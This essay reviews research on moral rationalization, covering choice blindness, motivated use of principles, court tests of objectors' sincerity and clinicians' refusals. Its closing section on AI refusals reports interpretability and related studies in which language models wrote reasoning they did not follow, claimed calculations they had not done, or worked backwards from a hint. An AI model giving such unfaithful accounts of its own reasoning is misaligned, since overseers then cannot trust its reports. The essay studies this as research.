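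The researchers had printed some of the statements on a slip of paper and glued it lightly to the first page. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off. This exposed reversed versions of the statements next to the participants' original ratings. The experimenter then asked participants to read out three statements from the first page and explain their answers. Two of the three had been reversed, so someone who had opposed email surveillance appeared to have supported it.

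For about 47 percent of the reversals, participants either corrected the reversal immediately or said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. But 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read what participants had said, and all agreed that 53 percent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original opinion at least once.

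Participants missed 31 percent of the reversals even when their original answer was an extreme one, 1 or 9. People who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing them.

The arguments that these participants gave for surveillance can't be what made them oppose it a few minutes earlier. But the study is weaker evidence about the reasons people give for opinions they did express, and those reasons may often be the real ones. Most people can see something in favour of each side of the surveillance debate, so the participants may have sincerely accepted the arguments they gave for a view they thought was theirs. Still, the study shows that people can fluently explain a moral opinion when their explanation has nothing to do with how they arrived at it, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the stated reason is the real one.

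The result also poses a problem for Haidt's account, although it looks at first like post hoc reasoning. Hall and colleagues point out that if people judged moral issues by gut feeling, the reversed statements should have felt wrong to them. Perhaps people have strong intuitions about incest but not about email surveillance.

Choice blindness seems reliable. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated it in a variety of domains, and *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) later applied the method to politics. But the exact percentages for moral opinions still come from one sample of people walking through a park.

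### Principles that fit the verdict

People can also pick a principle because it supports a verdict they already favour. This form of rationalization can be hard to detect because the principle may be respectable.

In *The motivated use of moral principles* (2009), Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues tested whether people's stated reasons cause their moral judgments by changing a detail that people say shouldn't matter. They first asked 238 students which facts about a victim are relevant to whether harming that person for a greater good is permissible, and 87 percent said race was irrelevant.

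Another 88 students read about someone who throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. In one version, the large man was called Tyrone Payton and the 100 people were members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he was called Chip Ellsworth III and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers never mentioned race, but expected the students to assume that Tyrone was Black and Chip was white. The students rated whether the sacrifice was justified and whether they agreed with general statements, such as that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save more people.

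The more liberal students supported sacrificing one person to save many more strongly when the victim was named Chip than when he was named Tyrone. The name made no reliable difference among the more conservative students. The researchers found the same pattern among 176 people who read about a badly injured man thrown off an overcrowded lifeboat, in versions that differed only in the man's name. They asked some of these people whether they would have answered differently if the victim had been of another race, and 92 percent said no.

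The researchers tested whether the liberals believed, on reflection, that past injustice gives us a special reason not to sacrifice a Black man. They gave 38 students both versions of the trolley story, one after the other. The students' two sets of answers were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98), and every student said that race shouldn't count. Liberals who read about Tyrone first tended to reject both sacrifices, and those who read about Chip first were more willing to accept both. They applied the same principle to both men, but which principle they favoured seemed to depend on whose name came first. Another explanation for the matching answers is that students who saw both names realized what the study was about and took care to look consistent.

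Conservatives did something similar when the subject was war. Among 144 students, the more conservative ones were more willing to accept unintended civilian deaths when Americans attacked Iraqi insurgents than when insurgents attacked American troops. In the final study, 92 students unscrambled sentences with words related to either patriotism or multiculturalism. Those who had seen the patriotic words were more accepting of Iraqi deaths, averaging 4.17 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.59 for the others.

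These results are suggestive but fragile, because the samples are small and the main result only just reached statistical significance in four of the five studies. The analysis of the 38 students appears to treat their 76 sets of answers as if they came from 76 different people. Each student's two sets were nearly the same, so this makes the evidence look roughly twice as strong as it is, and a correct analysis would probably not have found a significant effect. The researchers also combined questions about the particular sacrifice and questions about general principles into a single score, so we can't tell how much of the difference was in the principles people endorsed.

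No published study seems to have directly replicated the results about Chip and Tyrone. Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, tested a related idea in two preregistered experiments with 958 people in total. They found that the difference between the moral values liberals and conservatives endorse depends on which group the questions are about. This makes it more plausible that people adjust their principles to suit the people involved, but it doesn't confirm the Chip and Tyrone results.

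If the effect is real, the simplest removal test would miss it. Suppose a liberal student says it was right to sacrifice Chip because doing so saved 100 people. She would surely have condemned the sacrifice if it had saved nobody, so her stated reason passes the test. To detect the influence of race, researchers have to change the victim's name, which she never cited, just as they had to swap the candidates' genders in the nursing example.

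### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Professional philosophers might seem less likely to adjust their principles in this way, since they have usually thought about them in advance. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared philosophers with other academics and people outside universities by giving all three groups moral scenarios in different orders.

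Some of the scenarios tested the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. The usual examples are two versions of the trolley problem. In one, you can save five people by diverting a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person as a side effect. In the other, you save the five by pushing someone into the boxcar's path, which makes that person the means of stopping it.

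The order affected the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

This could happen because people want to be consistent. A philosopher who has just condemned pushing someone may feel bound to condemn diverting the boxcar too. If she does, she has little reason to endorse a principle that distinguishes between the two acts. If she had considered the diversion first, she might have approved of it, still condemned the push, and endorsed the doctrine to explain the difference.

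Unlike people with a political side to defend, these philosophers apparently had nothing to gain from either principle. They may have been trying to find one that fitted their verdicts, which is a normal way of doing philosophy. But if seeing the cases in a different order would have led a philosopher to another principle, the principle she endorsed didn't produce her verdicts. The study shows this for philosophers as a group but doesn't identify which individuals would have changed their answers.

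The result counted against what philosophers call the expertise defence. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains that supporters of this defence accept that irrelevant factors sway ordinary people's intuitions, but say nobody should assume the same of trained philosophers.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, again found order effects, and also found that the wording of a problem affected philosophers' judgments. Making philosophers wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case did not reduce these effects. The effects were no smaller among those who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue. This is a useful replication, though it comes from the same two researchers and mainly concerns judgments about cases, not the choice of principles.

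### Rules that people follow but can't state

Sometimes a person's verdicts do follow a principle, and the difficulty lies only in stating it. To show this, researchers have to identify the principle from the verdicts before asking anyone to explain them. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, did so for three principles:

- Action: causing harm by doing something is worse than causing the same harm by doing nothing.
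- Contact: causing harm by touching the victim is worse than causing the same harm without touching them.
- Intention: harm intended as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. This is the doctrine of double effect.

They wrote 18 pairs of stories, six for each principle, in which the two stories differed, as far as possible, in only one respect. For example, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the path of a boxcar, so that his body slows it and saves five people. Frank pushes the man off with his hands, which adds contact. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling but doesn't, so he causes the death by omission. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and also drops a man in front of it. Unlike Evan, Dennis doesn't need the man's body to save the five.

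On a website, 332 people rated these acts from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The study's paired design is a removal test. The average ratings differed in the direction the principle predicted for all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant for 17.

The researchers then showed participants pairs they had rated in line with a principle and asked them to explain the difference. The table gives the percentage of the 526 answers that were of each type. Some answers were of more than one type.

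| Participants' answer | Action | Contact | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a difference that could account for their ratings | 81 | 60 | 32 |
| Named a difference that could not | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Were unsure how to explain, or said they couldn't | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| Said that there was no moral difference | 2 | 13 | 17 |
| Said they had made a slip, or assumed facts not in the story | 10 | 32 | 29 |

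Most people could state the action principle, but fewer than a third of the answers adequately explained the intention pairs. The share may be lower in the general public, since a quarter of the sample had studied moral philosophy. People often recognized that physical contact had affected their ratings but rejected it as a reason. One participant thought they had been "fooled" because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man.

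Being able to name a principle doesn't prove that someone used it consciously. Participants had both stories in front of them and could have noticed the difference only then. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge this and say their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it.

The method could also exaggerate how many people were following a principle they couldn't state. The researchers asked for explanations only from people whose ratings fitted the principle, and some of those ratings will have fitted by chance. Someone who rated Dennis slightly more leniently than Evan for no particular reason has no principle to report. Such chance fits are more likely when the principle has a small effect. On average, the two ratings in a pair differed by 0.89 points for action, 0.47 for contact and 0.46 for intention.

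But chance can't explain why people found the intention pairs so much harder to account for than the contact pairs, because the differences in judgment were almost the same size for both. Chance may explain some of the claims to have made a slip, which were about equally common for both kinds of pair. Cushman and colleagues conclude that some of these claims were confabulations, but others may well have been true.

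Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, found a similar gap in a large online study of double effect, where people's judgments followed the principle but their justifications did not. FORRT's entry of the same title, in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, made by the Many Labs 2 project in 2018. The effect on judgments was in the same direction and still large, but about half the original size (1.35 standard deviations compared with 2.50). This supports the claim that people's judgments distinguish means from side effects. The replication result in the entry does not show whether people can explain the distinction, and most of the evidence on that comes from one group of researchers.

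### A grammar of morality

Marc Hauser, the philosopher Susan Dwyer and the legal scholar John Mikhail compare moral judgment to grammar. English speakers say "a lovely old wooden table" and immediately notice that "a wooden old lovely table" is wrong. Very few can state the rule for ordering adjectives, and many don't know there is one. But their judgments are consistent and extend to phrases they have never heard, so they must be sensitive to something like a rule.

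The argument about morality has the same structure. People's verdicts vary systematically with features such as whether a death was a means or a side effect, even in strange cases they have never considered. Most people can't state the principle that fits these verdicts. They probably weren't taught it either, since Cushman and Greene (2011) note that some of these patterns are already present in early childhood. On Mikhail's account, the mind breaks an act down into its causes and intentions, then applies rules to the result, much as it analyses the structure of a sentence.

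Under this alternative interpretation of dumbfounding, a student who condemns Julie and Mark but can't say why would be like a speaker who rejects a badly formed sentence but can't explain what is wrong with it. She would be unable to describe the rule behind her verdict, but it wouldn't follow that the verdict is arbitrary or comes from a burst of disgust.

The evidence for this interpretation is much weaker for incest than for the trolley problem. Cushman and colleagues point out that the dumbfounding interviews never showed that people's verdicts require anything more complex than the rule that sex between a brother and sister is wrong. Students could state that rule, even if they couldn't justify it. To find a hidden rule about incest, researchers could vary the story and see what changes the verdict. For instance, the siblings might have grown up apart, or the couple might be unrelated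 people raised in the same home. If people's verdicts followed a consistent pattern that they couldn't describe, the comparison with grammar would be much more convincing.

The mind may not even contain moral rules of this kind. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between acts and omissions and between means and side effects also affect judgments that aren't moral. Their evidence suggests that the distinctions affect moral judgments through these nonmoral ones. For example, if people see Evan as causing a death more directly than Jeff does, they may blame him more without following any special rule about actions. The principle would then accurately summarize their verdicts, but the cause would be the way they understand actions in general.

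Cushman and colleagues avoid this dispute by using "principle" to mean only a factor that consistently changes people's judgments. That is enough for the removal test, because if changing the factor changes the verdict, the verdict depends on it, whatever the mechanism.

### The four cases compared

| Case | What the person says | What caused the verdict | What a removal test would show |
|---|---|---|---|
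| No reason | "It's just wrong", or an admission that they can't explain | Unknown; perhaps an intuition, or an objection that nobody asked about | The person cites no further reason to remove. Researchers can still change other features, such as whether the couple are related, to find out what the verdict depends on. |
| False report | A plausible reason, which they sincerely believe | Something they didn't notice, or didn't think had affected them | Removing the stated reason makes little difference. Removing the real cause changes the verdict. |
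| Chosen principle | A general principle that supports the verdict | Something they wouldn't accept as a reason, such as the victim's race or the order of the questions | The stated reason may pass. Changing the real cause can change both the verdict and the principle. |
| Tacit principle | That they are unsure, that there is no difference, or a reason that doesn't fit their verdicts | A feature that consistently affects their judgments, such as whether a death was a means or a side effect | Removing the feature changes the verdict as the principle predicts, even though the person never cited it. |

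## Whether a reason found afterwards still counts

Anna blames Robert as soon as she reads that he isn't coming to help her move house. The next day she hears that his brother had offered to come instead and that Robert never passed the offer on. She didn't know this when she first blamed him, so it can't be why she did. It may still be a better reason for blaming him than any she had at the time.

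It may also become the reason she goes on blaming him. Suppose Ben persuades her to forgive a broken promise from someone who has spent months nursing his father. She might drop that complaint and still hold the unused offer against Robert. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, call this basis shifting, in which someone who holds a view on poor grounds later finds good ones and from then on holds the view because of them.

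The removal test can show whether the shift has happened. Suppose Anna learns that the brother never offered. If she then forgives Robert, the late reason had been supporting her verdict. If she looks for something else to hold against him, that suggests it hadn't. Researchers disagree about which response is more typical and about whether late reasons do any good.

### Learning from one's own behaviour

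Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that they often do. People act on instincts, habits and social norms as well as on reasoning, and these other influences carry useful information because evolution, experience and culture have shaped them. By inventing reasons for what they have already done, people can get at that information. The process has four steps:

1. An instinct, habit or norm leads someone to act. For example, a woman who knows nothing about snakes jumps back from one.
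2. She considers which beliefs and desires would have made this a sensible thing to do.
3. She settles on the likeliest of them, given what else she knows.
4. She adopts them as her own and uses them when she reasons about other situations.

The third step resembles a standard inference in probability theory:

P(beliefs, desires | act) ∝ P(act | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The left side is the probability of a set of beliefs and desires, given the act. It is proportional to how likely someone reasoning from them would be to act that way, multiplied by how plausible those beliefs and desires were beforehand. The belief that snakes shoot crossbows would explain the jump well, but it was hardly plausible to begin with.

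Suppose the woman starts out 30 percent confident that snakes are dangerous. She would jump back 90 percent of the time if she believed they were, and 10 percent of the time if she believed they were harmless. After she jumps, her confidence should rise to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79 percent.

This is false as an account of why she jumped, because she would have jumped whatever she believed. Cushman calls it a useful fiction. It is useful because many snakes are venomous, which is why the instinct exists. Now that she has the belief, she can warn her children or choose a safer place to camp, which the instinct alone wouldn't lead her to do.

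But the arithmetic gives the same result when the behaviour comes from a bad source. Suppose a landlord crosses the street to avoid people of a certain nationality because the people he grew up with avoided them. With the same numbers, he becomes 79 percent confident that people of that nationality are dangerous. The woman's conclusion is better than his only because her reaction came from a better source, and neither of them can identify the source by observing their own behaviour.

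Cushman has a partial answer. Someone who jumps away from a rubber snake will probably dismiss the jump as a mistake and learn nothing from it. In his response to critics, he adds that the mind should trust its more reliable sources and adjust the less reliable ones, but he leaves the question of how it would tell them apart for later work. He also says that by better reasoning he means reasoning that increases biological fitness, and that philosophers may want something else, which they usually do. Avoiding outsiders might have helped a group survive, but that wouldn't justify the landlord.

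### Objections to the useful fiction

Several replies published with Cushman's article dispute how often the fiction is useful. D'Cruz points out that whether rationalizing helps on average is an unanswered empirical question. He describes a scientist who ignores her colleagues' criticism and tells herself that her ideas are too original for them to grasp. If she comes to believe this, she may continue with a doomed project and lose the career she wants. Her story comes from wishful thinking, so it gives her no information drawn from an instinct or a norm.

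Berthelette and Kalbach doubt that people learn anything by rationalizing their habits. Someone who switches on the light when entering a dark room already knows what the switch does and wants to be able to see. If doing this out of habit wakes a baby, the person will say they forgot the baby was asleep. The person does not need to invent a new belief in either case.

Dahl and Waltzer argue that rationalization is rare. In one of Cushman's examples, researchers made people believe they had chosen one holiday destination over another, and people then rated the one they thought they had chosen 0.08 points higher on a six-point scale. Such a small increase is weak evidence that people reshape their desires to fit their choices.

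They also dispute Cushman's main example of a norm. In Fiji, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood, most of which is toxic. Cushman writes that most mothers obey simply because it is the norm, and that rationalizing could lead them to the true belief that the food is dangerous. But when the original researchers interviewed the mothers, most of them already believed that it could harm their babies. The correction is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the belief came before the avoidance. Women who had avoided the food for years might have formed that belief by rationalizing, as Cushman describes.

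Dahl and Waltzer's best evidence comes from their own research, in which the reasons people gave did seem to matter. They asked adolescents and adults about pushing one person to his death to save five others, and 81 percent said it would be wrong. Nearly half of these people explained that the victim had nothing to do with the situation. In a second study, they told participants that the victim had tried to kill the five, and only 27 percent thought pushing him was wrong.

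This is a removal test, and the stated reason passes it far more clearly than the reasons in the dumbfounding studies did. But the new version changed more than the victim's involvement, because it also made him guilty of attempted murder. In a fairer test, he would be involved but innocent, for instance because he started the trolley by accident.

### Reasons for other people

Haidt's persuasion links gave reasons a social role, but the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber go further. They think that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. If they are right, we should expect reasons to be one-sided and to come late, since people need them only when somebody might disagree. Anna has little motive to look for weak points in her case against Robert, but Ben has more, so the two should reason best when they check each other's arguments.

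Altay and Mercier use this theory against Cushman. They argue that if people rationalized to improve their own decisions, it shouldn't matter much whether anyone was watching, yet people feel less need to rationalize what they do in private. They also describe a 1989 experiment in which having to justify a choice made people choose worse. Irrelevant factors swayed them, though they expected their choice to be easier to defend. In another experiment, having to give reasons made people in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and people in the United States less likely to. Each group seems to have chosen what its culture would approve of.

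These experiments suggest a limit to what arguing can achieve, although they weren't about moral judgment. If people choose reasons their audience will accept, an audience that shares their prejudices won't correct them. Anna will learn little about the weaknesses of her case by discussing it with people who already dislike Robert.

A reason found afterwards can also affect what the speaker does later, whether or not it is true. Altay and Mercier point out that giving a reason commits the speaker to it. When Anna tells Ben that Robert was wrong to break a promise, she implies that she will keep her own. If she breaks one next month, Ben can hold her words against her. So the reason now affects how she behaves, even if it had nothing to do with her verdict on Robert.

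Reasons found afterwards can also defend verdicts that were right from the start. De Neys describes experiments in which people answered puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem as fast as they could, then took time to think. Good reasoners often gave the correct answer immediately but struggled to justify it until they had thought further. We know their later reasons were sound because anyone can check the arithmetic. A moral verdict is much harder to check without relying on the same kind of argument people use to defend it.

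### Reasons that someone else has

The philosopher Andrew Sneddon explains dumbfounding by how people reason together. He thinks psychologists have been wrong to look for the explanation inside the person judging, as both Haidt and Marc Hauser do even though they disagree about how people make moral judgments. If moral reasoning is partly a group activity, other people may hold some of the reasons for a person's verdict, so the person's inability to give reasons doesn't show that there are none.

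We often accept this about facts. A patient may be right to refuse to combine two medicines even if only her pharmacist could explain the danger. Gelpi, Cunningham and Buchsbaum similarly note, in their reply to Cushman, that trusting their community's beliefs saves people a great deal of effort. But they add that people who want to keep their place in a group may dismiss evidence against its beliefs.

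A student who can't say why incest is wrong may therefore be relying on reasons that other people could give. But communities also pass on rules that nobody can defend. To find out which is true, an experimenter could ask the student to name someone who would know the reason, then ask that person. Astuti and Bloch did something close to this in Madagascar, and they didn't find an explanation either.

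Even if an expert has a good reason, the student's verdict may not depend on it. The patient would presumably take both medicines if the pharmacist told her new research had shown they were safe together. But if the student would condemn incest whatever the experts concluded, she isn't relying on their reasons, even if those reasons justify her verdict.

### How rationalization escapes correction

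Schwitzgebel and Ellis are much less optimistic about reasons found afterwards, although they don't object to all of them. Someone who is rightly sure that it is wrong to kill an unwilling person for their organs can reasonably look for an argument that explains why. The search becomes rationalization, in their narrower sense, only when something irrelevant to the truth makes a person favour a conclusion and then biases the search for reasons.

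In the main example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a 20-dollar bill in change instead of a one-dollar bill. She notices at once and wants to keep it. She tells herself that he is a fool, that he sold her wet newspapers last week, and that everyone keeps extra change. If she had seen someone else keep the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two questions for detecting such cases. The first, a removal test, is whether Dana would be just as confident if she had none of these excuses. The second is whether she would find them convincing if she didn't want the money, which is the cause she doesn't mention, as in the study of Chip and Tyrone. Neither is decisive, because even a biased person sometimes finds a good argument, and people sometimes give up a conclusion they like when they can't find an argument for it.

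The example also doesn't fit Cushman's original definition of rationalization as something that happens after an act. Dana finds her excuses before she walks away with the money, and she might have handed it back if she hadn't found any. Cushman accepted in his response that rationalization can come before the act. When it does, a late reason not only explains a decision but also allows people to do what they would otherwise have thought wrong.

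In their reply to him, Ellis and Schwitzgebel argue that if someone believes a conclusion because of a reason, other people have three ways to change that person's mind. They can show that the conclusion is false or unsupported, that the reason is false or unsupported, or that the reason doesn't support the conclusion. If the reason given isn't the real one, only the first is likely to work. If the seller proved that last week's newspapers were dry, Dana would just think of another excuse.

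She can't easily correct herself, because she will examine her excuses rather than her wish to keep the money. Looking harder may make things worse. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite research in which people thought they were less biased than others, and suggest that someone who searches for bias and finds none may become more confident.

On one view, an argument's origin doesn't matter if other people can judge its quality. A chemist may have discovered the structure of benzene in a dream, but colleagues could still test the idea. Schwitzgebel and Ellis reply that good arguments are harder to tell from bad ones in moral questions, and that a whole community may be biased in the same direction. This is a serious problem for Mercier and Sperber's claim that people can correct each other, because opponents can't correct a prejudice by exposing bad arguments if somebody is defending it with a good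 one.

### A sound late reason and a respectable bad one

Suppose a mother in Fiji avoids a certain shellfish because everyone around her does, and later concludes, correctly, that it could poison her baby. Cushman would say she has learned something from the norm. Mercier and Sperber would expect her neighbours to challenge the claim if they had any reason to doubt it. On Sneddon's view, others may have known about the poison all along. Schwitzgebel and Ellis would not object either, provided she now avoids the shellfish because of the danger.

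We can check this because the taboo also covers some harmless related seafood. If a nurse convinces her that one of these foods is safe and she starts eating it, the danger has become her reason. If she believes the nurse but finds a new objection, she is probably still following the taboo or worrying about what her neighbours will think.

The second case is a 2002 study by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner, which Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe. Participants assessed college applicants who had either excellent school results and mediocre admission test scores, or the reverse. Photographs showed whether each applicant was Black or white. The participants had earlier taken a test for a kind of racial prejudice that most people who have it would presumably deny.

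Participants who had scored high on prejudice tended to rate Black applicants lower. They also tended to say that test scores mattered more than school results when the Black applicant had the weaker test score, and the reverse when the Black applicant had the weaker school results. Participants with low prejudice scores didn't show this pattern. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cautiously conclude that many of the prejudiced participants may have been rationalizing. Because the study compares groups, it can't show which participants were rationalizing.

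Either criterion is a respectable reason for rejecting an applicant. If the assessor tells a colleague only that test scores matter most, the colleague will find nothing to object to, however carefully they argue about it. Sneddon's point doesn't help either, since some admissions experts could probably defend each criterion. And an assessor who learns from his own behaviour, as Cushman recommends, may conclude that test scores really are more important and apply this to the next hundred applicants.

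The mother and the assessor both found their reasons afterwards, so the timing can't be what is wrong with his. The important difference is that she would change her decisions if her reason turned out to be false, while he would apparently keep his decisions and change the reason. An observer can see this only by comparing several of his decisions.

### What courts ask of objectors

A court that hears a moral objection usually has only one of the objector's decisions to consider, and the objector may explain it badly. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how well such a person has to explain himself. Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel in a foundry. After about a year the foundry closed, and his employer moved him to a department that made tank turrets. All the other remaining departments made weapons too. He asked the company to lay him off, and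 when it refused, he quit and applied to Indiana for unemployment benefits.

At a hearing, where he had no lawyer, Thomas testified that helping to produce arms violated his religion. Yet he said he could in good conscience work for a company that supplied raw steel, even if some of it might end up in weapons. He had also consulted a friend at the plant, another Jehovah's Witness, who saw nothing "unscriptural" in the work. Thomas decided that his friend read their religion's principles less strictly than he did.

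The hearing officer found that Thomas had quit because of his religious convictions, but denied him benefits because Indiana law required a good cause connected with the work. The Indiana Supreme Court also ruled against him, by three votes to two. It thought he had made a "personal philosophical choice" and that the religious basis of his belief was unclear. It noted that he was "struggling" with his beliefs and couldn't state them precisely, and found his acceptance of steelmaking inconsistent with his objection to turrets.

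The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this decision, with one justice dissenting. Chief Justice Burger wrote that religious beliefs "need not be acceptable, logical, consistent, or comprehensible to others" for the Constitution to protect them. Thomas had drawn a line between making steel and making turrets, and it wasn't for judges to call that line unreasonable or to decide whether he or his friend understood their religion better. They only had to determine whether the evidence supported the finding that he had quit because he honestly believed his religion forbade the work.

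This tests whether the belief was sincere and whether it caused the person to quit. A man who sincerely believed that his religion forbade weapons work, but who quit because of the pay, would fail. Whether the belief could justify quitting doesn't matter. Thomas's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the Indiana judges seemed to have attacked the nature and basis of Thomas's belief, not his sincerity. Thomas had also looked for a transfer and asked for a layoff before quitting, which supported his case.

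But Thomas had a rule, which was to take no direct part in making weapons, and he could apply it to a new case when the officials asked about steel, so he wasn't dumbfounded. He had trouble saying exactly where the line fell. That makes him more like someone with a tacit principle than someone with no reason, so his case is weaker support than it might seem for an objector who can say only that something is wrong.

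The protection covers only religious beliefs, and a state can override it if that is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Justice Rehnquist, the only dissenter in the U.S. Supreme Court case, objected that officials would have to examine whether each claimant's belief was religious and sincerely held. Otherwise, he wrote, any dissatisfied employee could quit and claim that a personal belief required it.

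The Court had already relied on sincerity in *United States v. Seeger* (1965), a case about military service. Congress exempted men who opposed all war because of their religious training and belief, which it defined in terms of a Supreme Being, but not men with a merely personal moral code. Seeger left open whether he believed in God, but professed a devotion to goodness and virtue for their own sake. The Court ruled in his favour, holding that the exemption covered any sincere belief that had the same place in a person's life as belief in God has for an orthodox believer. Officials couldn't reject an objector because they thought his belief was false, but they could ask whether he truly held it.

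A court can judge sincerity more easily than faithfulness. If someone is honestly mistaken about why they quit a job or refused to fight, a court may be unable to discover the mistake from their testimony and conduct.

### What some philosophers ask of clinicians

Doctors and pharmacists sometimes refuse to provide legal treatments on moral grounds. The philosopher Robert Card argues that they should have to state their reasons and let others assess whether these are reasonable. If a pharmacist refuses to sell emergency contraception because he believes it ends pregnancies, a reviewer can check whether it does. If he says he disapproves of sex outside marriage, the reviewer can ask why his disapproval should keep customers from getting the drug. If he says only that selling it would be wrong, the reviewer has nothing to assess.

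Another philosopher, Jason Marsh, objects that this requirement is either too easy or too difficult to meet. If any coherent argument is enough, most objectors can find one, since philosophers have defended nearly every position on abortion. If the argument must convince people who don't share the objector's outlook, hardly anyone will succeed, and many people who want the treatment to be available will fail too. Critics who reject the demand for reasons can require sincerity instead, as the courts did with Thomas.

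Card's proposal also favours people who are good at arguing, and the choice blindness experiments suggest that a reviewer who hears a good argument learns little about whether it led to the refusal. But the quality of the reason matters to the patient too. Thomas's objection cost Indiana some unemployment benefits, while even a sincere refusal by the only pharmacist in town may leave a patient without treatment.

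The table applies the three tests to three imaginary clinicians who refuse to provide a treatment.

| Clinician | Sincerity (*Thomas*, *Seeger*) | Consistency (the Indiana court) | Merit of the reason (Card) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every patient but can't say why | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Refused at first without a reason, then found a sound one | Passes | Passes if she follows the reason in other cases | Passes |
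| Gives a sound reason, but refuses only patients of one nationality | Passes if she is unaware of her prejudice | Fails | Passes |

Only the consistency test reliably catches the third clinician, and only if there is a record of whom she refused. The test can also go wrong, as it did in Indiana, where the judges overlooked the rule behind Thomas's decisions. Before concluding that an objector is inconsistent, a reviewer should look for a rule that explains all the decisions, including one the objector can't put into words.

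## How AI refusals and their stated reasons come apart

A reviewer needs a long record of refusals to show that a clinician refuses only patients of one nationality. With a language model, a researcher can produce such a record in an afternoon by repeating a request and varying one detail. Researchers have made limited use of this method. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Of these, 68 collected the models' verdicts, 33 asked for justifications, and 28 checked whether the verdicts stayed consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. A study needs both justifications and consistency checks to find out whether a stated reason affected the verdict.

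### Three kinds of explanatory text

A model can give the tenant a reason at three different points:

- Working before the answer: the chain of thought, in which the model might discuss the landlord's rule and the unlocked door before it refuses.
- The reason given with the refusal: usually a sentence or two addressed to her, such as the warning about strangers getting in.
- An explanation on request: what the model writes if she asks, a few messages later, why it refused.

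When a model explains a refusal on request, the explanation can't have affected the refusal, whereas reasoning it wrote before refusing could have. Anyone who had read the conversation could write a similar explanation, so a plausible one isn't evidence that the model has special knowledge of why it refused.

The three texts can also give different reasons. A model might write in its reasoning that the request looks like fraud, but mention only the other residents' safety in its reply to the tenant. If she sees only the reply, she will miss the more accurate reason.

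### Working before the answer

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the most direct comparison between a model's written reasoning and the computation behind it. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts and traced how these patterns affect one another. The full account, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), covers Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model by today's standards.

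When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's written working was faithful. The researchers found a pattern inside the model representing the step it had written down, taking the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't easily calculate, it sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. When they included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint, inventing steps that led to that answer.

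The example with the hint is the strongest evidence, because the researchers could see where the steps came from. Finding no trace of a calculation is weaker evidence, because Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts. The calculation could have taken place in the part it missed. The method also takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words. A handful of examples can show that a model's written working is sometimes unfaithful, but not how often.

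Other research suggests that this kind of mismatch isn't rare. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic showed that two more advanced models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, routinely wrote reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers.

For refusals, a simpler question is whether writing out its reasoning changes what the model does. Pattison and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with and without a thinking mode on requests for help evading indefensible rules. It helped with 9.7 percent of them with thinking and 9.9 percent without. Thinking may have changed some individual answers in each direction, but it didn't make the model more likely to help overall. This fits the earlier finding that, in one model, the start of the chain of thought largely determined whether it would refuse a harmful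 request. Neither result shows that the written reasoning is false, since reasoning that has no effect on a refusal can still describe its cause.

### Trolley problems, before and after

Writing the reasons first does change some of a model's moral choices. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 trolley problems about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In each problem, the models had to choose which of two groups to save. Each group had one to five members, and the groups differed in features such as age, gender, fitness and social status. In some runs the models reasoned step by step before deciding, and in others they decided first and then gave their reasons.

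Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were about outcomes, such as saving the most lives or the people with the most years ahead of them, and eight were about duties, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The researchers then subtracted the proportion of duty-based reasons from the proportion of outcome-based ones, which gave a score from −1 (only duties) to +1 (only outcomes).

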